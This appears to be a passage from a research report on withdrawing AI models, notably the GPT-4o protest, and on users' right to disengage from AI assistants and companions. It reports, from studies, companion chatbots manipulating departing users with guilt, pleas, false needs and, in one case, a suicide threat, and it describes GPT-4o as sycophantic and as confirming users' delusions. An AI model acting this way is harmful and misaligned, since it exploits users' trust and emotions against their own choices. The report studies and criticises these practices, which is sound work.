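| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

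The protesters therefore wanted more than their old model back, and very few asked for money. The exact percentages are less certain. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, not that of themes or demands. For this check, five AI models and one person recoded 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good. The average account posted about ten times, so the figures give extra weight to the most active campaigners. Neither study can show what share of GPT-4o's users objected to losing it, or how those users fared afterwards.

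### Losing a companion

People had grieved for AI companions before GPT-4o was withdrawn. In 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play from it, and a case study that Lai summarises found that users experienced the change as their companion's death. A provider can therefore take away what a user values in a companion without shutting down the app or changing the companion's name.

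When another app, Soulmate, shut down completely, the researcher Jaime Banks found that users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. How they coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as an idea or a set of data could try to "reincarnate" it on another service, but users who believed it existed only within that app had nothing to move.

Many GPT-4o users seem to have thought of their companions in the second way. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another mourned an "emotional support cryptid" called Hugh and wished for a chance to say goodbye. The company had ended the relationship before she could, whereas some companion apps make it hard for users to say goodbye and leave.

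People also grieve for relationships that harmed them, so the grief does not prove that the companion was good for them. But the distress is a harm caused by the withdrawal, and OpenAI had helped to cause the attachment by training the model on what users liked. The company acknowledged some of this in 2026, when its help page accompanying the announcement said the change might be frustrating for people whose use of the model had affected "how you thought through ideas or navigated stressful moments".

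### Protecting some users and cutting off others

If OpenAI believed what its officials reportedly said in private, it had good reason to withdraw GPT-4o. It could not identify in advance everyone the model would harm, and a written warning would do little for a person whose delusions the model was confirming. Users' praise could not settle the matter, because a model that flatters people tends to leave them satisfied. A similar problem arises with patients who approve of a stimulator, because the current itself may be causing their approval.

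That is not a reason to dismiss all the praise. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Another model might have done the same for him. But his parents, who were not the ones talking to GPT-4o, can judge whether the relationship has improved. Outsiders cannot tell from the lawsuits and petitions how many users the model helped and how many it harmed, so they cannot check whether OpenAI struck the right balance.

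OpenAI's conduct also only partly fits the safety argument. From August to February, the company offered the model only to paying users, although a subscription does not protect anyone from delusions. It then kept a version available to developers, who could use it to build a companion app. Perhaps it thought that adults who chose GPT-4o ran less risk, and that most developers used it for other purposes. But OpenAI was able to restore the model for six months, so it could have given a few weeks' notice before removing it the first time.

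The safety argument also makes it more important for a company to be open about its reasons for withdrawing a model. Someone who thinks a model disappeared because few people used it has no reason to be careful about recreating it elsewhere. If she knows the company was worried about sycophancy, she can ask friends whether the model agreed with her too readily. Bye and Kuhlmann's standard is that the justification should be in proportion to the disruption, and by that standard OpenAI owed its users the safety reason as well as the commercial ones.

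A forced exit might even help someone who wanted to stop using GPT-4o and could not. But it would not deal with the loneliness or workload that had made her rely on the model, and she might switch to another. For others, sudden removal could be dangerous. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had an AI companion based on GPT-4o, feared that the loss could lead to suicides. She was attached to the model herself, and the studies of the protest did not test her prediction. Still, a company that believes some of its users are fragile enough to be harmed by a model should expect that removing it could harm some users too.

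### Notice, overlap, export and continued access

Advance notice is the easiest remedy to provide. In February 2026, users had 15 days, which is enough to save important conversations and say goodbye but not to rebuild a working routine. With that much notice, the office manager would have to test a replacement on tenants' letters and council reports during two ordinary weeks of work. Posting under the hashtag peaked around this second removal despite the notice, but this does not show that notice was useless, since the removal was final and the campaigners had had months to organise.

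A period of overlap, when the old and new models are both available, does more for people who rely on a model for work. The office manager could give both models the same letter, see where the new one went wrong, and adjust her instructions before she had to depend on it. Subscribers got about six months of overlap after August, though OpenAI had not planned it. Most usage had moved to newer models by January, but we can't tell how much the overlap helped, because OpenAI had also changed the default and most users could no longer choose GPT-4o.

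The drawback is that a harmful model stays in use for longer. A provider could reduce the risk by closing the model to new users and adding safeguards for existing ones, but safeguards can change what people are trying to keep. In Wu's study, a fifth of the posts with demands objected to such interventions. A provider that adds safeguards should at least tell users, so that they do not spend the overlap learning to work with a model that differs somewhat from the one they knew.

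Exporting a user's history helps with a different part of the loss. The office manager's drafts, notes and standing instructions would be useful with any competent assistant, and saving them poses little danger to anyone else. Export would also help a Soulmate user who thought of her companion as data, but not the person who wrote about Rui, because the old conversations do not contain the model that produced the replies. Export works well only if another service can read the files. Wu cites research suggesting that without portable data, customers are easier to lock in and have less power to negotiate when a service changes.

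Continued access comes closest to preventing the loss. A provider can keep an old model for existing subscribers, offer a fixed version through the API, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that people can run it themselves. The API is a limited substitute because ordinary users would need some technical skill or somebody else's app, and because OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had known. Publishing the weights would give users the most security, but the company could not take them back if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

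Which of these measures a provider owes users depends on why it is withdrawing the model. Notice and export should be routine, because they cost little and an ordinary upgrade is rarely urgent. Overlap between the old and new models should also be normal when people have used the old one for a year or more, and it should last longer when the replacement behaves very differently. A provider with evidence of serious harm may be right to shorten the overlap or refuse continued access, but it can still explain why, let people save their history and direct those in distress to human help. Providers should not have to run every old model for ever, because each one takes money and attention that could go to the models most people use.

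The lawsuits could make providers less willing to offer overlap. If courts decide that GPT-4o's emotional style was a product defect, a company that keeps a similar model running for attached users may increase its liability. Lawyers for the plaintiffs already credit their suits with pushing OpenAI to act. A court or legislature that wants to protect both attached users and those the model might endanger would therefore have to define a responsible withdrawal, so that companies don't have to choose between the two groups.

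### How far the comparison with explantation holds

The withdrawal of GPT-4o resembles the removal of Rita Leggett's seizure-warning implant. In both cases, a company's decision took away an aid that people had learned to work with and come to rely on, against their wishes. Lai describes users who spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building routines around its answers. Much of that effort lost its value when OpenAI replaced the model, just as an implant patient's skill in reading her device's signals is useless without the device.

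Researchers had fitted an algorithm to Leggett's own brain, whereas GPT-4o was the same model for millions of people. Its personal aspects were mostly the saved conversations and the users' own habits, which survived the change. For practical work, someone who switches models therefore keeps more than a patient does after an implant is removed. The difference is smaller for companionship, since one user compared having to use a new model to "meeting a new person".

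Leggett's loss was more serious than most because she was ill and had no alternative, whereas GPT-4o users could open GPT-5 or a competitor's assistant the same day. Many of them denied that these were equivalent, and those who had used GPT-4o as a companion may have been right. But a model that writes worse poems or seems colder can still serve as a replacement, and the office manager could probably use one to write next week's letters. Leggett's loss is most comparable to that of someone like Estrella, who believes that the model kept him alive, though he could at least try another one without an operation.

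Unlike NeuroVista, OpenAI was still operating and still ran a version of GPT-4o for developers, so it could not say that continued access was impossible. But it had a reason to withdraw the model that NeuroVista lacked for its device, because the model some people wanted to keep may have been harming others. A provider can sometimes keep a model for some users and withdraw it from others, but only if it can tell who is at risk.

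Removing an implant is more dangerous than withdrawing a model because it requires surgery, but surgeons need the patient's consent, which gives her some power over the decision. OpenAI did not need its users' consent to remove GPT-4o. Unless a contract or the law entitles users to notice and time to adjust, they get these only if the company chooses to offer them.

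## Companion chatbots that make it harder to leave

Companion apps offer an AI friend or romantic partner. When users say they are leaving, the chatbot sometimes gives them a reason to stay. The people who protested about GPT-4o had the opposite problem, because they wanted to keep a chatbot and could not. The companies behind most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when conversations last longer.

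### What the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) provide the main evidence in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (latest version October 2025). They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. Most people apparently just close the app, so no reply can delay them.

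The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app. No real user was trying to leave, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells".

Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used any of the tactics.

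These figures do not show that the companies planned the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random, and a possessive reply may reflect how somebody wrote the character. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, from training or from neither.

### What happens after the goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random, either a plain farewell or one of five tactics. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated how inclined they would be to quit it.

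| Reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds in the chat afterwards | Wish to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
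| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |

The researchers did not test the remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The rating experiment used a cooler plain goodbye, "Okay. That's all for now."

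All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. After the chatbot hinted at "one more thing", participants sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the plain goodbye, and stayed about 82 seconds longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an increase of up to 14 times, a ratio that is large because so few people answered the plain goodbye. Part of the increase follows from the wording, since participants had to write back to learn what the one more thing was.

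The researchers had paid these people to chat and told them when to say goodbye, so few can have been attached to Jessie. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. We can't infer from this how someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year would respond. She might find a plea much harder to refuse, or she might have learned to ignore it.

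The tactics also differ in how much they put people off. Restraint and emotional neglect made readers far more inclined to quit, and pressure to respond had a smaller effect. Premature exit and fear of missing out made no significant difference. A company that wanted longer conversations without losing customers would therefore choose the fear-of-missing-out hint, which held people longest and annoyed them least. But these readers were imagining an app they had never used, and their stated wish to quit may not predict whether actual users would leave.

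### Staying without enjoying it more

After chatting with Jessie, participants rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of "one more thing". For all five tactics, anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words but not for the extra time, which suggests that annoyed participants wrote a quick retort and left. Guilt did not account for any of the effects, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short a time to start feeling responsible for a chatbot.

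Expected enjoyment did not explain the longer conversations either. In the follow-up experiment, people who received the hint expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who received a plain goodbye (57 out of 100 in both groups), although they were more curious (68 against 51). Participants gave these ratings after any extra conversation, which may have affected how they remembered the moment.

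De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Others were less patient, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol."

### Leaving for good

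Ending a relationship with a companion chatbot can be harder than ending a chat for the night. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to break up with a character based on a mentally ill figure from a book, the chatbot replied that it would kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but she said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

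Some obstacles to leaving cost users money. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. Their sample was small, and some participants had already posted about their experiences online, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are.

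*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five popular companion apps including Replika, suggests that these cases are not unusual. The researchers sent each companion only one message saying that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most replied with sadness or asked them to explain why, and Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" The audit also found commercial obstacles to leaving. Four of the five apps did not make clear how to cancel a subscription, and all five sold their own virtual currency, which can leave departing users with a paid balance that they cannot spend elsewhere.

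A user's decision to leave a companion chatbot prompts an attempt to keep her. The clinical cases contain nothing quite like this. Some patients felt much worse when their stimulation stopped, but the device did not adjust the current in response to their decision to stop.

### When a plea to stay is manipulation

By Cassinadri's test, an influence is harmful if it bypasses a person's autonomous and rational thought. The tactics that look worst do not always do this. "No, you're not going" is crude, but about a third of the participants who answered it pushed back, one of them with "weirdo...". They understood that the message was meant to keep them from leaving, and they rejected it. An adult who has chosen a possessive character for a role-play might even enjoy such a message.

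"I need you" is harder to classify. It gives the user a reason to stay that she can consider, but the reason is false if the chatbot has no needs. The bypass test alone would miss this deception, because deception works through a person's reasoning by supplying false information. "One more thing" is honest only if the chatbot has something worth hearing to add.

The polite replies are closer to real bypassing of the user's judgment. Someone who has decided to go and knows she is talking to software, but still stays to comfort it, is acting on a social habit that her own judgment does not support. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, the researcher Michal Luria says that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing it does not change how their brains respond.

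Another test of an influence is whether it still works once the person notices it. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of De Freitas's work, people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. A good reason for staying would not usually weaken in this way. But noticing may not be enough, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design said it had influenced them anyway. De Freitas told Karpas that people are poor at detecting the fear-of-missing-out hook, though his own data are more mixed. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but that did not make them want to quit.

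Critics could fairly say that the audit counts some ordinary social behaviour as manipulation. Premature exit was the most common tactic it found, but a friendly host also says "You're leaving already?" at the door, and people often need several goodbyes to end a phone call. Even without the premature exit category, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative.

The plain goodbye in the Jessie experiment included a warm wish for "a calm and peaceful day", and people left soon afterwards. A companion can therefore be kind without trying to keep the user from leaving. A host who says "so soon?" normally means it, lets the guest go when she repeats that she is leaving, and does not profit from the delay. A clear ending may also be good for the user. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion communities, found that people reached closure more easily when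 they had ended the relationship themselves and knew it was final.

A reply to a goodbye seems manipulative when it adds a false or empty reason to stay, or plays on a courtesy the user would not, on reflection, think she owed. This is so even if the company did not intend it. Rauh and colleagues define a "dark pattern" by its effect on the user's choices and welfare, regardless of the designer's intent. That is the right way to protect users, although intent still matters in deciding how much blame a company deserves.

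### Breaks, reminders and disclosure

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an operator must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, and at least every three hours during continuing use it must remind the user that the companion is artificial and suggest a break. The law does not require break reminders for adults.

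An earlier, stricter draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", and to send the three-hourly notice to everyone, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that a coalition of trade groups, including TechNet, opposed the bill while it still contained the engagement clause. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

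New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers users of all ages. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. The governor's announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, listed this requirement under "Interrupt extended use", but the notice does not have to mention a break. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

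Neither law does much about how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. A notice every three hours will rarely appear as a user is leaving, and most users already know the information in it.

### New rules on leaving, mostly for minors

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Hawaii's is already in force, and nine more take effect in 2027. Two of those nine directly address users' attempts to leave. From 1 January 2027, operators in Washington must take reasonable measures to stop companions from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account (Washington State Legislature, bill text). Users will be able to sue under the Washington law (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating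 AI Companion Chatbots*). In Oregon, a chatbot may not send a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to stop talking (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

These rules would cover "I need you" but perhaps not a hint like "one more thing", which expresses no distress and kept people chatting longest in the experiments. Washington's list gives examples under a broader ban on manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, so a court might still find that such a hint breaks the law.

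The larger omission is that this part of the law does not cover adults. A 30-year-old in Washington will receive a notice every three hours that her companion is not human, but the companion can still tell her how lonely it will be without her. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked legislators to extend the ban to all users. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) pushed in the other direction, objecting that the bill's definitions were too vague for companies to know how to comply.

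State enforcement against Character.AI has focused on child safety and privacy. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. The company is now bankrupt, and 40 attorneys general warned in October that a buyer could reverse its voluntary restrictions on what minors could do on the platform, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to auction the platform along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The sale could include chats from people who had stopped using the app but hadn't deleted their accounts.

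Ordinary consumer law may fill part of the gap. Chen and Hiniker point to the dating company Match Group, which had used misleading notices of romantic interest to sell subscriptions. A federal order now requires it to make cancellation simpler. Regulators could demand the same of companion apps that hide how to leave.

A narrow rule about farewells could protect adults as well. Once a user says she is leaving, the companion could say goodbye, however warmly, but it could not ask a question, hint that it has something left to tell her or claim to be hurt, unless she had deliberately chosen a character that behaves this way. This would also partly answer the complaint about vagueness, because a regulator could test an app much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending it a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies.

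## What exit options protect

A user who leaves a companion chatbot may lose her files, her routines or a source of comfort, even when the chatbot says goodbye politely. How much she loses depends partly on her exit option, or the way she disengages. She might take a break, cut down gradually or move to a competitor. Patients with implants have had similar options, though seldom all of them at once.

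### Six exit options

The table compares six options by how well each protects a person's function, preferences, sense of self and circumstances. It includes continued access, though that isn't a way of leaving, because Rita Leggett and many GPT-4o users wanted it and anyone who leaves gradually needs it for a while. The ratings are judgments based on the cases, since nobody seems to have compared the options in a trial.

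| Exit option | Function | Preferences | Sense of self | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Safe if she can restart the system quickly | Strong: she can reconsider without the system | She can compare how she feels with and without it | Safe if brief and planned |
| Gradual reduction | Strong: she can practise, and reverse a bad step | Weak, because the influence continues for a while | She has time to get used to the change | Strong: she can take work back in stages |
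| Full stop | Weak if she relies on the system | Ends new influence but does not undo the old | Good if she felt estranged, bad if she felt restored | Weak without preparation |
| Removal | As for a full stop, but harder to reverse | As for a full stop | As for a full stop, but more final | Ends upkeep, but may require surgery or lose her data |
| Transfer to another system | Fairly strong for practical work | Replaces one influence with another | Weak if she is attached to one particular system | Strong if her files move too |
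| Continued access | Strong while the provider can support it | None, because the influence continues | Strong if the system feels like part of her | Strong, but dependent on the provider |

A pause is most useful for protecting a person's preferences, because she can reconsider them without the system and then go back to it. The Dutch patient with mania needed pauses for this reason. But a pause is safe only if restarting is easy. The Amsterdam patients with OCD felt much better within half an hour of restarting their stimulators, whereas MA, the veteran who had left his charger at home, could not restart his. If the office manager's provider deleted her saved history whenever she suspended her subscription, she could not pause without a permanent loss. She also won't learn to write grant applications during a short pause.

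Reducing use gradually is better for skills and work. She could take back the council letters first, because she once wrote them well, and leave the grant applications until somebody has taught her to write them. But the system keeps influencing her while she decides whether to continue. This may not matter much with a useful assistant she has come to rely on too much, but it matters a great deal for someone like the woman whose companion chatbot threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. She had good reason to stop at once.

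Stopping an implant is clearly different from removing it. A patient can have her stimulator switched off and keep the electrodes, so she can start again without another brain operation. Software users can easily overlook the same distinction. Someone who no longer opens an app has stopped using it, but the company still has her account and her conversations, and may try to sell them, as in the proposed auction of Character.AI's chats. Deleting the account is the closest equivalent to removing an implant. It carries no surgical risk, but she may permanently lose any files she hasn't saved first.

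Transfer works well for letters and reports, but badly for the person who felt that a companion called Rui would not be Rui on another model. A new assistant will also influence its user's preferences, but switching may make the old one's influence easier to notice. The office manager learns something about both assistants if the new one suggests an option the old one never mentioned.

No single option would have suited both Leggett and Hannah Galvin, who wanted her seizure-warning implant out. A right to disengage would have to let people choose among options and leave the least reversible one until last if there is time. The office manager could begin with a planned week without the AI, then use it less, export her files, and delete her account only once she was sure.

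### Arguments for a right to disengage

Consent to a continuing relationship is worth little if the person cannot withdraw it. If the office manager would lose her job by giving up the assistant, her daily use of it shows mainly that she wants to keep the job.

A user also needs a way to find out what she thinks and can do without the assistant. This supports a right to come back as well as a right to leave, since few people would try a week without a system if they might lose it for good. A provider that charged returning customers more would discourage such trials even if it never stopped anyone from cancelling.

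Other arguments concern the provider's power. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a company or organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company tends to take complaints more seriously when it knows that the people complaining could leave. The GPT-4o protest fits this fairly well. OpenAI restored the model within days, but only for paying customers, whose departure would have cost it revenue. It may have limited access for other reasons, such as the expense of running an extra model.

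Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If everyone who could manage without an assistant gave it up, the remaining users would be the most dependent, and their complaints would put the least pressure on the provider. A right to leave therefore does not replace a provider's duty to listen to the people who stay.

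Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the US Republican Party, goes further and objects to power that nobody has yet used. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies it to the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising. It follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and without answering for it. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment, and the slave will probably adapt his behaviour to keep the master content. In Pettit's image, freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence.

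The office manager's provider can change the model, the price or the assistant's advice without asking her. Even if it never does anything she would object to, she depends on its goodwill. People may also adapt to such power without noticing. A GPT-4o user who avoided mentioning her sadness, in case the system switched her to another model, would have been acting a little like Pettit's slave. The comparison with slavery is far too strong for a software subscription, but one of the main differences is that a subscriber can leave, and that difference shrinks as leaving gets harder.

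The people who make an algorithm can dominate others through it, even if software has no will of its own and so cannot itself dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose view Hamilton discusses, think that government by algorithm could reduce domination because it removes officials' discretion, but they accept that an algorithm may carry out its makers' will. Hamilton's remedy is to give individuals ways to hold both algorithms and their developers to account. Exit alone would be a poor remedy if every competitor had the same powers, because the office manager would face those powers again after switching.

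Republicans accept some interference. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank someone for locking the drinks cupboard. On this view, the office manager would be no less free if she asked her assistant to refuse to help with letters on Fridays, provided she could change the arrangement. A provider that imposed the same limit without consulting her would be exercising the kind of power that republicans distrust.

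Finally, a person who can leave is less exposed if her provider fails, as NeuroVista did. The office manager could prepare by saving her files every month and doing a few tasks without the AI, even if she doesn't plan to stop using it.

The argument about power seems the most important of these because it also applies to satisfied users. Someone who loves her assistant may not currently want to withdraw consent or test herself without it, but she still has good reason to want its provider to know she could leave.

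### When leaving is only a formality

All these arguments assume that people can use the right. The office manager can cancel her subscription in a minute, but if she can no longer do her job without the AI, her freedom to cancel is of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)*, an analysis of catastrophic risks, describes the same problem in organisations that run finance, medicine or infrastructure with AI. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. On this analysis, the test is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice.

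Gutoreva and colleagues cite a stronger version of the worry, the "Sovereignty Trap", in which regaining independent judgment becomes prohibitively difficult. This would be a serious objection if it described most users, but the experiments on working without AI did not measure how hard it is to recover a lost skill.

The objection shows what a right to disengage would have to include. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise, and tested transition procedures. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes three requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Developers would document how a person can take a task back from the system. Organisations would monitor their operators' abilities over time instead of certifying them once. Before blaming an operator for an accident, investigators would ask whether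 she had a real chance to take over. The paper also recommends that designers count a user's deliberate disengagement as a success, which few companies that earn money from longer use would do voluntarily.

These proposals come from a theory, and no trial shows that they would keep people capable. They also cost money. A sensible version for the charity might be to have a colleague who can teach grant writing and to have staff work without the assistant one morning a week. Users would also have to practise themselves. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* compares this to physical fitness, where people already accept that they must use an ability to keep it.

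### Pressure to stay and pressure to stop

A person may have the skill to stop using an assistant but keep using it because they would fall behind others who do. Suppose the charity has five caseworkers, all of whom would rather write difficult letters themselves. If one writes her own while the other four use the assistant, she will finish fewer letters and look slow. Each of them therefore has a reason to keep using it, even though they would all prefer that nobody did. The charity faces the same problem when it competes for grants. If its rivals can produce an application in a day, the funder may shorten the deadline for everyone.

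Schools can create similar pressure. A student who writes without AI may get lower marks than classmates who use it. Those marks matter to her now, while the benefit of having learned more may come years later.

An individual right does little about this, because the pressure comes from the group. The caseworkers could solve their problem only by agreeing on a rule, such as a shared limit on the assistant or deadlines that a person can meet without it. The 2025 Recommendation on neurotechnology from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, takes a similar collective approach to devices that measure or influence the nervous system. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, employers should introduce such devices only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Workplace systems can put implicit pressure on workers to comply, according to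 the summary, and children can face coercion from peers as well as from the school itself.

Employers can fairly reply that they already require staff to use email and accounting software, and that a housing charity that answers tenants twice as fast with AI has a good reason to want everyone to use it. If staff had an absolute right to refuse, tenants would sometimes get worse service. But an employer can insist on prompt, accurate letters without requiring employees to discuss every decision with the assistant. If an employee wants to stop using it, the employer can also give her lighter work for a few months while she readjusts. The case for this is stronger if the employer introduced the assistant and so helped create her reliance on it.

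People can also face social pressure not to use AI. Bye and Kuhlmann cite experiments in which people expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI, and they were right. In other research they cite, people gave up some of their own money or other benefits to punish peers who had relied on AI. A right to disengage should therefore protect the choice to use AI as well as the choice to stop. If people had to disengage to be respected, they would face a new social pressure in place of the old one.

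### People whom stopping would harm

Some people would be much worse off without the system. Leggett lost the confidence that her implant had given her, and MA became suicidal when his battery ran out. Bye and Kuhlmann make a similar point about AI, reporting that many neurodivergent people find it easier to think in conversation with a system that does not tire and does not require them to read faces or hide their natural manner. They argue that for some users, the alternative to talking to an AI is silence, because human company is not available.

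A rule meant to prevent dependence can also take AI companions away from people who never asked to stop using them. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, major platforms responded by removing companion features, which cut off millions of users from their past interactions.

A right to disengage belongs to the user, who may choose not to exercise it, so it gives a regulator no reason to end her use on her behalf. It should also come with protection against being cut off, which Leggett lacked.

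Measures between a free choice and a ban are harder to judge. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, distinguishes "soft" measures, in which an assistant detects over-reliance and suggests stopping, from "hard" ones, such as a time limit. It also notes that some developers already let models end conversations to protect the models' supposed welfare, while users have no similar protection. The comparison is slightly unfair, since users can close the window whenever they like, but they may lack help when they want to stop and keep failing.

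*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some young users recognised they were overusing chatbots, while others wanted to stop but struggled to. Many asked other people how to cut down. The study recommends "ease of exit" as a design goal, and warns that sudden restrictions can make a companion seem to have died and that rigid controls often erode trust. Its evidence comes from people who chose to post about their problems, so it cannot show how many teenagers want such help. But it suggests that a limit the user asked for and that tightens gradually would be a better first step than a lockout.

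Adults deserve at least as much say. An assistant could offer the office manager a limit and let her decline it. Removing the limit later should be as easy as setting it, unless she had asked for a delay. Doctors have a further duty when stopping is dangerous. If a patient with Parkinson's disease wants to give up stimulation, her doctors should warn her about withdrawal syndrome and plan the safest way to stop, but the danger does not entitle them to ignore her request.

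### Co-regulation and fiduciary duties

Some researchers would put less weight on leaving and more on improving the relationship while it lasts. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that a person and her AI form one cognitive system, and that safety has to come from the two regulating each other, which they call cognitive co-regulation. The human would set goals and make value judgments, and the AI would find patterns and explore alternatives. To keep the human from handing over her judgment, the assistant would have to justify its suggestions, indicate its uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

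They reject the older idea that a human supervisor can always step back in and take control. They think this is no longer realistic once a system carries out long tasks by itself and changes the strategies the human was supposed to use to supervise it. If they are right, an occasional chance to stop may come too late to protect anyone's judgment, and what happens during ordinary use matters more.

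This is a good reason to improve ordinary use, but also to keep the exit. If the assistant changes how the office manager evaluates its advice, it may also change how she evaluates the co-regulation. She could feel that she and the assistant were correcting each other when she was agreeing with nearly everything. A period without the assistant would give her an outside comparison. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework directly, and that an account developed mainly for chatbots may not apply to agents.

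Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose fiduciary duties for brain-computer interfaces that use "brain foundation models", which are large AI models trained on recordings of brain activity. Fiduciary duties are the strict obligations that doctors and lawyers owe to people who depend on them. A user of one of these interfaces cannot check how it interprets her signals, and it may act within milliseconds. The proposal would therefore require care, confidentiality and loyalty, with loyalty meaning that her interests come before the company's.

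They give the example of a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm. The AI model may detect that her brain is preparing a movement before she is aware of deciding to make it. A system built only for speed might move the arm at once. Under their proposal, a second AI, the "guardian model", would let the device use the early signal to get ready but not to move the arm until she had consciously formed the intention. If the first model's predictions began to diverge from what she consciously did, the system would recalibrate to give her conscious signals priority.

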